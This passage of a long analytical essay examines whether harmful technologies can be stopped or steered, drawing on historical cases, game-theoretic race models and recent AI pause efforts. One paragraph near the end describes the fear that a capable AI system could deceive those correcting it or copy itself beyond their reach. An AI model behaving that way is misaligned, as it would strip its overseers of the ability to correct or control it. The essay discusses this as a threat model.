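Enough opposition can stop a technology, but steering development well also requires comparing the technology's harms with those of the alternative. The withdrawals of lead and CFCs went well partly because scientists could measure the damage and check that the substitutes did less. Public fear is a poor guide to this comparison because a reactor accident is in the news for weeks, whereas coal smoke, like leaded exhaust, kills people gradually and leaves no obvious sign of the cause. Societies are therefore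 likely to be too strict with technologies that fail dramatically and too lenient with those that do steady damage.

Nobody knows yet whether restraint on solar geoengineering is a mistake. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* questions whether even research is wise, partly because it may never be clear when climate change has become an emergency that justifies geoengineering. Supporters of research answer that the world may one day need geoengineering quickly and should know what it does. Small outdoor tests would show how the particles behave in real air, though not how the whole climate would respond. Opponents who say that geoengineering has not been proved safe have blocked some of the experiments that would help determine whether it is.

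## What the historical cases show together

The table compares the main cases. "Failure" means an attempt at control did not hold, and the dates give roughly how long each attempt or outcome lasted.

| Case | Claim tested | Outcome | How long | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, aluminium, jet engine | Invention | No restraint; rival inventors succeeded | Hours to a few years apart | Clear demand, several people able to try |
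| Safety bicycle | Steering | Redirection | Since the 1890s | Safer design was also faster |
| Solar panels | Steering | Redirection, incomplete | Since 1994 | Governments paid for the early market |
| Leaded petrol | Steering | Withdrawal | 1973–2021 | Substitutes, few makers, harm hard to see |
| CFCs | Steering | Withdrawal | 1978–2010 | Makers could sell substitutes, air samples exposed cheating |
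| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Adoption, steering | Delay of better guns, control of use | About 250 years | No strong outside rival until 1853 |
| British textile machines | Adoption | Failure after some delay | 1696–1843 | Rivals gained quickly, smuggling was easy |
| Strong encryption | Adoption | Failure after some delay | 1976–1999 | Easy to copy, foreign sellers |
| Hydrogen bomb | Invention, adoption | Failure | Three months from advice to decision | Hostile rival, large advantage |
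| Spread of nuclear weapons | Adoption | Restraint in most countries | Since 1945 | Protection by allies, large and detectable plants |
| South Africa's bombs | Steering | Withdrawal | Since 1991 | Threat had faded |
| Nuclear weapons in war | Steering | Restraint | 81 years | Fear of retaliation, shame, luck |
| Recombinant DNA | Steering | Delay, then redirection | Seven months, then rules from 1976 | Few laboratories, one main funder |
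| Biological weapons | Adoption | Restraint in the US, failure in the Soviet Union | Since 1969; until at least 1992 | No inspections, little military value |
| Human cloning | Adoption | Restraint | Since 1997 | Little demand, medical risk |
| Gene-edited children | Adoption | Restraint, one known breach | Breach in 2018 | Embryo testing as a substitute, threat of prison |
| Mirror bacteria | Invention | Restraint so far | Since 2024 | Little to gain, still hard to make |
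| Reactors in Italy and Germany | Adoption | Withdrawal | Since 1987 and 2023 | Other fuels available, strong public fear |
| Solar geoengineering | Adoption | Restraint | Since 1974 | Benefits arrive late and go to everyone |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Adoption | Delay | Months | Ordinary trials as a substitute |

In all four failures, either foreigners could get the technology from somebody else, as with textile machines and encryption, or the governments that built it expected their rivals to have it too, as with hydrogen bombs and germ weapons. The successes are more varied, but most had several favourable conditions at once.

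### Conditions that make control easier

The size of the advantage seems to matter most. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons since ancient times and concluded that states care most about a weapon's military value. Most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, such as bullets that leave glass in the body. But they think states sometimes give up useful weapons too, because governments also weigh how horrible a weapon is and fear that an enemy will use it on them in return.

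It also matters who gets the advantage and when. The gains from solar geoengineering would be spread across the world and arrive decades later, whereas a company that sells an encryption product gets the money at once.

People give up a product more readily when something else does the same job. The substitute does not have to exist when they decide to give up the product, as the case of CFCs showed. But it does have to be less harmful, or the change makes things worse, as when coal replaces nuclear power.

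An agreement is easier to reach when it needs fewer countries, but it is not ideal for only one country to be able to build the technology. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one analyst's conclusion that rivals are unlikely to think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Britain's ban on exporting textile machines had the same weakness, because it was meant to protect Britain's lead.

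Rules also have to be clear and possible to follow. Scharre and Lamberth contrast the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which has worked well so far, with early limits on submarine warfare. Those limits required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships, which made the submarines easy to sink, so navies stopped complying.

### Why checking is difficult

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections meant to make agreements hold often reveal too much. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

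In their model, a state that has promised not to arm can secretly invest in a weapon. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone finds out. If it does not succeed, the other side still detects the attempt with probability τ. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, the state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, and G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

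Suppose k is 1, λ is 10%, S is 10 and G is 50. The promise holds if τ is at least a third. If the weapon is worth 100 instead of 50, τ has to be almost 90%. Better detection can therefore make up for a larger advantage, but it usually requires more intrusive inspections, which may make the inspected state less safe. Sometimes no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could monitor, but Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required.

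Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that almost all technology has civilian uses, which governments don't want to restrict. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives more reason for hope. For each of the three types of nuclear treaty it covers, it reports that the strongest widely used system for checking compliance has had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems did. This suggests that governments can learn to check better, though a system that somebody had cheated without being caught would also have no known failures.

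### The Collingridge dilemma

Controls also depend on someone knowing they are needed. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that this knowledge usually comes too late. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and once the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

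Collingridge's example was the car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the lead in petrol. By the time people understood these harms, so much else depended on the car that changing it was very hard.

The dilemma often makes harmful technologies hard but not impossible to control, because neither half of it is always true. Henderson described the danger of leaded petrol within about two years of the first sales, and governments withdrew CFCs after whole industries had come to rely on them.

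*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests the dilemma on about forty years of environmental and safety problems and reaches a similar conclusion. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, since even a new kind of factory burns fuel and discharges chemicals that scientists already understand. Nuclear reactor accidents are harder to predict, but operators can add several layers of protection without knowing exactly what will go wrong. The article finds that control is hardest when scientists have only just discovered how the harm occurs, when the harm depends on how people behave, or when the technology is too vaguely defined to regulate.

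It puts ozone depletion among the hard cases because the mechanism was new. Leaded petrol does not fit this pattern well, since lead was a known poison yet took far longer to control than CFCs. Perhaps the harm from small doses counts as a new mechanism, but the industry's hold on the research seems to explain the delay better.

Collingridge's solution was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several of his suggestions, such as keeping more than one technical option available. They note that a system of many small units leaves more options open than one made up of a few large, specialised plants. By this standard alone, solar panels are a better choice than nuclear reactors.

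Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. Croy replies that prediction is a matter of degree. The effects of electric cars, for example, were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers a more formal answer, using a model in which people learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, and expansion is irreversible. The firm in charge may gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure. The paper proves that society gets the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator caps how fast the firm can expand and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. This result assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, and the model has no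 rival firms or countries, so it applies better to a new chemical in one country than to a weapon in an arms race.

### Forgotten technologies and false restraint

Maas has made the largest attempt to list technologies that people delayed or gave up. He gives each of his roughly 160 candidates an admittedly subjective rating for the strength of the restraint. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he says English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. He also lists OGAS, a Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled, and the radioactive "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned.

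Maas argues that cases of restraint are easy to miss. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but cancelled projects get little attention. Even historians who find these projects may misread them. If a government dropped a weapon because it was too dangerous, later readers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have worked. Both errors make restraint look rarer than it was.

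The opposite error is to count a technology as restrained when it was unworkable or not worth having. Some of Maas's examples have this problem. He includes Japan's supposed ban on firearms, which was not a ban, and Teller's enormous bomb, which would have wasted most of its energy. The flying shuttle was late only because nobody had thought of it. He blames the decline of the early electric car on a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries seem a likelier reason. AI Impacts' list of cases it has not yet investigated has a similar problem, since it includes airships alongside CFCs.

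Maas acknowledges this problem. He says people stopped some projects because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that concern about risks, treaties or public opinion seems to have been the real reason in only a few. His list will probably shrink a good deal as people study it, though new cases may also turn up.

One way to separate the two kinds of case is to see whether somebody else later made the technology work. Russia's tests suggest that the nuclear-powered cruise missile may have been feasible when the Americans cancelled it. Another way is to read what the decision-makers wrote at the time. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought it would probably work, so Truman would have shown real restraint by following their advice.

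### Why nobody can calculate a base rate

Nobody has the counts needed to calculate a base rate, the share of tempting but harmful technologies that people have given up. The two errors above would distort any estimate in opposite directions.

Suppose people gave up 100 out of 1,000 tempting technologies, a rate of 10%. If records survive for nine in ten of the technologies they adopted but only one in ten of those they gave up, a historian will find 810 that were adopted and 10 that were given up, and the rate will look like 1.2%. If the historian also mistakes 40 unworkable ideas for cases of restraint, it will look like 5.8%. With enough of these mistakes, the apparent rate could exceed 10%, and nobody knows how many there are.

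Even with perfect records, the rate of restraint would depend on what counts as one case. If nuclear weapons count as a single technology, the rate is zero, because somebody built them. If each country that explored a nuclear weapons programme counts as a case, the rate is 21 out of 31, or 68%. If only the countries that launched a programme count, it is 7 out of 17, or 41%. The countries are also not independent cases, because many of them relied on the same American protection.

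*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also points out that few technologies, if any, have been able to raise output tenfold, so there is hardly any record of attempts to regulate one. The closest parallels are early farming and the machines of the industrial revolution, and the paper finds no compelling evidence that regulation could have done much more than delay their effects. That is fair, but Britain was trying to keep its machines to itself, not to prevent an industrial revolution, so its failure is only indirect evidence about whether one could be prevented.

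The cases are therefore more useful for learning which conditions help than for estimating how often restraint succeeds.

### The technological completion conjecture

Some people think the outcome is certain in the long run, whatever the rate has been so far. The most careful version of this idea is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

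The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, not particular machines. It allows people to choose between designs and to get some capabilities sooner than others. Bostrom believes it because neglected capabilities become easier to reach as general knowledge and tools improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. For example, chemists and cell biologists are making mirror bacteria easier to build without trying to.

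Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach even with unlimited effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even if research in general continued.

No finite record could show that either of these had happened. Even if people have gone a thousand years without some capability, a defender of the conjecture can say they will get it later. If research stops, the conjecture's condition no longer holds, so the conjecture has not failed. A finite record could not prove it either, because there would always be capabilities left to obtain.

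History can still provide evidence about whether the conjecture is plausible. If the chance of somebody developing a capability were 1% every year, it would almost certainly arrive eventually. But if the chance were 1% in the first year and then halved every year, the total chance would stay below 2% however long anyone waited. The conjecture therefore depends on the yearly chance not falling towards zero too quickly. Better tools raise that chance, while bans, lost skills and lack of interest lower it. The shorter delays that Potter found for recent inventions suggest that the chance has usually risen, though his list includes only inventions that somebody made.

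Even if the conjecture is true, it does not support the whole pessimistic thesis. Bostrom says that people may obtain a capability and never use it. The conjecture also doesn't specify when a capability will be obtained, and a delay of two centuries would matter a great deal to everyone alive during that time.

### How much of each claim survives

The invention claim holds up best across the cases. When many people want something and know roughly how to make it, stopping one of them achieves little. In none of the cases did people permanently prevent an invention that they badly wanted. Human cloning comes closest, but few people want it, and the method already works in monkeys. The claim is much weaker as a prediction about the next few decades, because people can delay an invention by making fewer attempts at it.

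The adoption claim is false as a general rule, since countries and companies have turned down many useful technologies. It is strongest when rivals threaten each other, the advantage is large and quick, and nobody else will protect a country that refuses. The claim can mean that everybody will adopt a technology or only that somebody will. Most countries have never had nuclear weapons, which refutes the first meaning. But nine nuclear powers are enough for a catastrophe, and a single holder of a germ that could spread around the world would be too.

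The historical cases support the steering claim least. Governments have eliminated some profitable products worldwide and made others much safer. The claim still applies mainly to technologies that people want because they cause harm, especially those that people can hide, and to old systems that are expensive to replace.

Most of these corrections came after the damage had begun. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that letting controls catch up later works only if natural systems can absorb the damage without sudden or irreversible collapse. The successes are therefore less reassuring about a technology whose first serious failure might be permanent.

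## Whether the historical argument carries over to AI

The most explicit attempt to apply the history of technology to AI is the essay in which Barnett and colleagues compared humanity to a stream. Their argument has five steps:

1. People discover technologies in roughly a fixed order, each one soon after it becomes possible.
2. When a technology offers quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages, people may be able to delay or regulate it but cannot forgo it.
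3. AI that does whole jobs without human help will offer such advantages.
4. People will therefore build it, and it will eventually replace nearly all human labour.
5. This will do much more good than harm, so people should speed it up.

A pessimist can accept every step of the argument except the last. The authors have a commercial interest in being believed. They end their essay with a job advert for their company, Mechanize, in which they ask software engineers whether they want to help "accelerate the inevitable". Luke Drago, who wrote the most detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, has an opposing interest. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users and help them stay in work.

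### Whether AI had to come when it did

Barnett and colleagues offer one piece of evidence from AI's own history. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, that the computing power needed to train the language model GPT-4 only became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. This short gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the computing power available depends partly on how many chips people have bought, and they bought more as they became interested in AI.

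Drago points to decisions that sped AI up. Google published its design for the transformer, on which modern language models are based, when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation with donors who expected no return, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, and the examples show only that people can affect how soon a technology arrives, not whether it does. But the timing matters if researchers need time to make the technology safe.

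Chance can affect whether a technology is developed, not only when. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, there might be no AI industry today. A determinist can reply that any civilisation that avoids such disasters will still develop the same machines. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that the future is already fixed.

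The same invention can also have different effects in different places. Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but their script needed thousands of characters, and the invention changed much less there than in Europe. So someone can be sure that automation is coming and still think it is undecided who will own the machines and get the income.

### How large the advantage would be

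Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons, British textile machines, American encryption and the printing press to show that people cannot forgo a powerful technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. But these rulers wanted to control what printers published, not to do without presses. And Spain and Italy stayed Catholic, though probably more because of the Inquisition than because of licensing.

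AI could still be a stronger case than any of these. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one adopts AI and grows by 30% a year while the other refuses it and grows by 3%. After ten years the first economy is about ten times as large as the second. Nobody knows whether AI will raise growth this much, but no country could comfortably ignore a rival that grew so fast.

By the same arithmetic, if a country adopts AI cautiously and its safety rules reduce growth from 30% to 25% a year, its economy is about a third smaller after ten years than it would have been without them. Refusing AI altogether would have made it about 90% smaller. Competition therefore creates much stronger pressure against refusal than against caution, at least while caution slows growth only modestly. A third is still a large gap, and a government that feared war might not accept it.

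Barnett and colleagues also argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. A person using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a good reason to expect firms to want autonomous machines. It doesn't show that they will want machines that nobody can switch off or correct, since a robot doesn't need to be like that to clean a room.

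### Forecasts and rival views of history

The argument depends on AI becoming as powerful as its advocates expect. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide forecasters of AI's effects into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They trace much of the disagreement to three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

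In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the rate at which coal output doubled and concluded that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that each technology eventually levels off but that a succession of them produces endless exponential growth. His critic Theodore Modis thinks the whole process will level off too. But when Modis fitted a curve that levels off to American internet use in 2005, he expected use to settle at about 72% of the population, and it has since passed 90%.

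Past data can't easily decide between them, because the two curves start out almost the same. A quantity x that levels off at a ceiling K typically grows at the rate

r × (1 − x/K)

where r is the rate at which it would grow without a ceiling. When x is 1% of K, it still grows at 99% of that rate, so a forecaster would hardly notice the ceiling.

Fisher and Severini are right that these forecasts often rest on a belief about the shape of history. They go too far in suggesting that evidence can't settle much. AI systems have become far more capable since they wrote, which counts against the view that progress was about to stall, though it doesn't prove that progress will continue. Their distinction between sceptics and transformationalists also matters for pessimism. A pessimist has to be a transformationalist, because a sceptic who thinks AI will stay weak has no reason to fear that nobody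 can control it.

### How AI compares with earlier technologies

The historical cases suggest several conditions that make a technology easier to control, and AI meets only some of them. The most favourable is that few organisations can train the most capable models, because training takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest features. The data centres that house the chips can use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. A large training run resembles a nuclear weapons programme in needing scarce equipment and facilities that are hard to conceal.

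A finished AI model is like encryption software in that anyone who has the file can copy it. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Several companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Running a copy still requires chips, but far fewer than training the model did. Governments therefore have much more control before a company releases a model's weights than after.

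AI also brings benefits right away and at every stage of its development, whereas human cloning and solar geoengineering offered their backers little for decades. Because AI has so many uses, a general ban would eliminate tools for translation and medical research along with the dangerous systems. Banning only the dangerous systems would require identifying them, and experts disagree about which ones they are.

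It is also hard to check whether a country is keeping an agreement. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't easily tell whether they are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, the inspector might have to see commercial or military secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Researchers are working on ways to check that reveal less, but no government has yet relied on one for a treaty.

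Better software may gradually weaken controls on chips. Suppose the number of chips needed for a given capability halved every year. A model that took 100,000 chips in 2026 would take about 100 in 2036, which a small company could buy and hide. Controls on chips could then delay that capability for years, but not permanently, unless governments kept tightening them.

Together, these conditions make it very unlikely that every country will forgo AI. Governments have a better chance of controlling a few of the largest projects while those projects still need rare equipment.

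### Whether AI development is an arms race

A common argument against slowing down AI is that a less careful rival would then win. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, tested this argument with simple two-player games. In the first, an arms race, each player has ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the other games, building also creates a chance that both players lose everything. The table gives the average gain or loss for one player.

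| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If there is no chance of catastrophe, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. If catastrophe is certain, building is never the better choice. If the chance is 50%, each player's best choice is to do what the other does, so if neither is building, neither has a reason to start.

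If p is the chance of catastrophe, a player who builds alone expects a payoff of 9 − 20p, which is negative when p is above 45%. A player whose rival is building expects −1 − 10p from building too and −10 from holding back, so building is better as long as p is below 90%.

Grace made up these numbers, and says that the real cost of human extinction is not ten times the cost of building AI. If each player lost 100 units in a catastrophe, two players who were both holding back would have good reason to keep doing so once the risk was above about 8%. The 90% figure would stay the same, because a player whose rival is determined to build faces the catastrophe whether or not it builds too. A high risk therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, but it helps a country much less if its rival has already decided to build.

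Each side also acts on its own estimate of the risk. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5–10%, which is close to the 8% at which the best choice changes. A company whose leaders think the risk is 1% will see an ordinary arms race, even if everyone else thinks the risk is high enough that nobody should race.

In a more complicated model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between building AI quickly and making it safe. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. The more careful side still does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it gives up its chance of finishing first. Grace says the model probably isn't very good and that the answer changes with the assumptions. The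 model still shows that "they are racing, so we must race" doesn't follow automatically.

### Whether a delay would be worth having

Grace thinks people overestimate the economic forces behind technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These examples show that large benefits don't guarantee quick development. But many more people are trying to build AI than were working on penicillin in the 1930s, so neglect is unlikely to delay AI much.

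She also criticises treating a temporary delay as worthless. A one-year delay gives eight billion people another year, in which some of them can work on safety, governments can change, and voters can learn more about the danger. She quotes one of her critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who warned that two years after one group could destroy the world, five more would be able to. An agreement among the leaders would therefore only postpone the danger unless progress in chips and software also stopped.

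Both can be right, since postponing a deadline is useful if people use the time well. Delay also has drawbacks. Keller expects lives to be lost if unions hold back self-driving cars. Some countries made this mistake with nuclear power, and avoiding it requires slowing dangerous systems more than useful ones.

### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in the early 2000s. It doesn't require anyone to stop a technology permanently, so even people who accept Bostrom's completion conjecture can favour it. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen, leaving the world exposed for five years. If people delayed the danger by two years and brought the defence forward by three,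 both would arrive in year twelve, which would close the gap without changing what people invent.

This conflicts only slightly with the claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Some inventions do depend on others, but as Drago points out, nobody needs a bigger arrow before they can make a bigger shield, and tools for attacking computers don't in principle have to come before tools for defending them.

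His main example of changing the order is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported before it could compete. He overstates its success by saying that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, since the share is nearer a third. He also cites the American Moon landings, which created an early market for integrated circuits. Both efforts needed governments willing to fund them for years.

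Drago wants researchers to develop AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He suggests personal models that act for one user, systems that small groups can run on their own computers, and narrow tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thinks firms must build these soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on them. In 2025 he argued that assistants were more useful than autonomous agents, but agents have since improved a great deal, so the market may not favour assistants for long.

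His proposals also show that different harms can require opposite remedies. Spreading capable models widely helps prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but it also increases the danger that somebody will use a model to make a weapon. Anyone who wants to steer AI has to decide which danger is worse, or find a way to reduce one without increasing the other.

It can also be hard to tell protective research from research that adds to the danger. Researchers developed ways to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly to make AI safer, but the same methods helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in money and sped up the whole industry. Safety research is most protective when it does little to make systems more capable, or when it removes a larger danger than it brings closer.

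### From "someone will build it" to "I may as well build it"

The history of technology does not support the common inference that if someone will build AI, nobody can make it safer. Steam boilers, cars and refrigerators all spread widely, and governments later made each of them less dangerous. Keller uses the end of the British Empire to argue that the way a society reaches an outcome can matter as much as the outcome. India, Canada and Australia all became independent, but only in India did hundreds of thousands of people die in the process.

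Some people go on to argue that if AI is coming anyway, one more engineer or company may as well help build it. This can be partly right, because in a large field somebody else can often do the same job. But Drago notes that AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, and that Meta reportedly offered one a billion dollars, then raised the offer after he refused. Companies would hardly offer so much to people they could easily replace.

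Drago also accuses the founders of Mechanize of acting as if they don't believe their own argument, since an inevitable cause doesn't need recruits. He compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet urging people to join it. The accusation is a little unfair, because Barnett and his co-founders say that the outcome is inevitable but its timing isn't, and they recruit to make it happen sooner.

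That defence depends on whether it is better to have AI sooner. If AI will arrive whoever builds it, so will its benefits, and an extra engineer only makes both arrive sooner. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years. The founders expect taxes, investments and charity to support people who can't earn a living. Drago replies that governments funded by oil revenue often neglect their citizens, and that governments funded by the output of machines would be tempted to do the same. Even if AI is inevitable, both sides still have to argue for their view of how those people would be treated.

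Some people who fear AI build it because they hope a careful company that develops it first will make it safer than a careless one would. This argument assumes that people can influence how the technology develops, so someone who thinks they can't do that can't use it. As Grace points out, it also requires the careful company to know how to make its system safe and to have enough time left after racing to do so.

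### The technical question

History can't show whether anybody will find a way to make very capable AI safe. In the successful cases, such as refrigerators, a less harmful design already existed or chemists soon found one. Researchers have not solved the corresponding problem for AI, called alignment, which is to make a system reliably pursue what people want even when it is more capable than they are.

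The social question is whether companies and governments would use a safe design if they had one. Redirection leads to a good outcome only if researchers also find such a design in time. If there were a 50% chance that they found one in time and a 50% chance that everyone who mattered then used it, the chance of both would be 25%. If the historical cases make a reader more hopeful about people's ability to steer technology, that reader should raise only the second number.

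If no safe design is possible, governments can't redirect the technology and would have to prevent it altogether, which is the hardest kind of control to achieve for AI. If a safe design is possible but expensive, how many developers adopt it depends on competition. So the historical argument is weakest against people who expect a cheap technical solution and strongest against those who expect none. Delay could help in either case by giving researchers more time to find out which group is right.

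### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Grace's game shows how this could happen. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% and players would lose ten units in one, a player should build once they think the rival is more than 20% likely to build. A fairly weak suspicion would therefore start the race, even though both players might prefer that nobody built. If the loss is 100 units, the threshold rises to 92%, so people who take the danger more seriously have less reason to act on rumours about a rival.

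Warning about a technology can spur its development just as boasting about it can. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary gives the example of the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to tell President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Zachary probably gives the letter too much credit for the Manhattan Project, since at first it led only to a small committee, and a British report in 1941 did more to start the full project. But his general point stands, because the fear of a German bomb was enough to start a race even though Germany was making little effort to build one.

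Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, advises readers to notice who says that AI is inevitable, since companies that sell it gain when customers believe they have no choice. He offers smartphones as a precedent. For years people treated children's constant use of them as a fact of life, and then many American schools banned them to protect pupils' attention and mental health. This was a small change in how people use a technology that still exists, but it reversed something that had looked settled.

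Nobody has measured how much such beliefs speed up AI. If every large company would make money from AI whatever its rivals did, fear of those rivals would add little speed. Such beliefs matter most for decisions that would otherwise be hard to justify, such as releasing a system before testing is complete. In those cases, better information about what rivals are actually doing could slow the race without a treaty.

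### What Ellul's followers say about AI

Some scholars who apply Ellul to AI think the debate about future dangers overlooks a present one. In *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Heystee (2023) discusses the fear, which Bostrom did much to spread, that a very intelligent machine might escape human control. Heystee defines a thing as out of control if it works against human purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. Heystee argues that technology as a whole already meets this definition, because modern society is organised for efficiency rather than for any human end.

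People brought leaded petrol and CFCs back under control, which is evidence against the view that harmful technologies cannot be avoided. Leaded petrol stayed on sale because companies defended it and officials gave way, so the only resistance to removing it came from people. The fear about AI is that a capable system might deceive the people who tried to correct it, or copy itself out of their reach. No earlier technology could do that, so past successes at withdrawing products are weaker evidence that people could control a harmful AI system than that they could control another harmful chemical.

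Other writers use Ellul to examine particular products. *Normativity and Productivism* (2026) argues that AI tools which translate sign language serve the economy's demand for output and do not aim to include deaf people in society. In Ill Will, a writer named Azaïs argues similarly that AI makes people behave like machines and that talk of superhuman AI helps to conceal this. Interviews with deaf people or office workers could test these claims about what a tool does to its users. Even if confirmed, the claims would not show that the effects are unavoidable, because designers could ask the same people what they wanted and build something else.

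*Totalitarian Technics* (2025), a paper about AI programs that take notes for doctors, contrasts Ellul with Lewis Mumford. Both thought modern technology dehumanised people, but Mumford believed people could still redirect it, while Ellul denied that a democratic form of it was possible. Note-taking software seems to fit Mumford's view better. A hospital can use the time the software saves to let doctors talk to patients for longer or to give each doctor more patients, and managers, insurers and governments decide which.

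## Attempts to slow or redirect AI since 2023

In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* lists Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, did not sign. Some critics of the AI industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored how people were already misusing AI.

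No laboratory announced a pause. Google was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may have nearly met the letter's terms, but apparently for its own reasons and without giving anything up, so this does not count as restraint.

Governments and companies responded mainly with reporting rules and promises. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about very large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic had promised in September 2023 to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The same month, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a plan for the whole industry. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous abilities would pause some of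 its work and notify the others, who would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. Companies did pause training in 2026, but mostly after accidents, and no company had to pause because another had.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but companies could have spent six months of 2023 securing their computers and model weights, work that OpenAI and Anthropic were still doing in late 2026.

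### Weaker promises and more money

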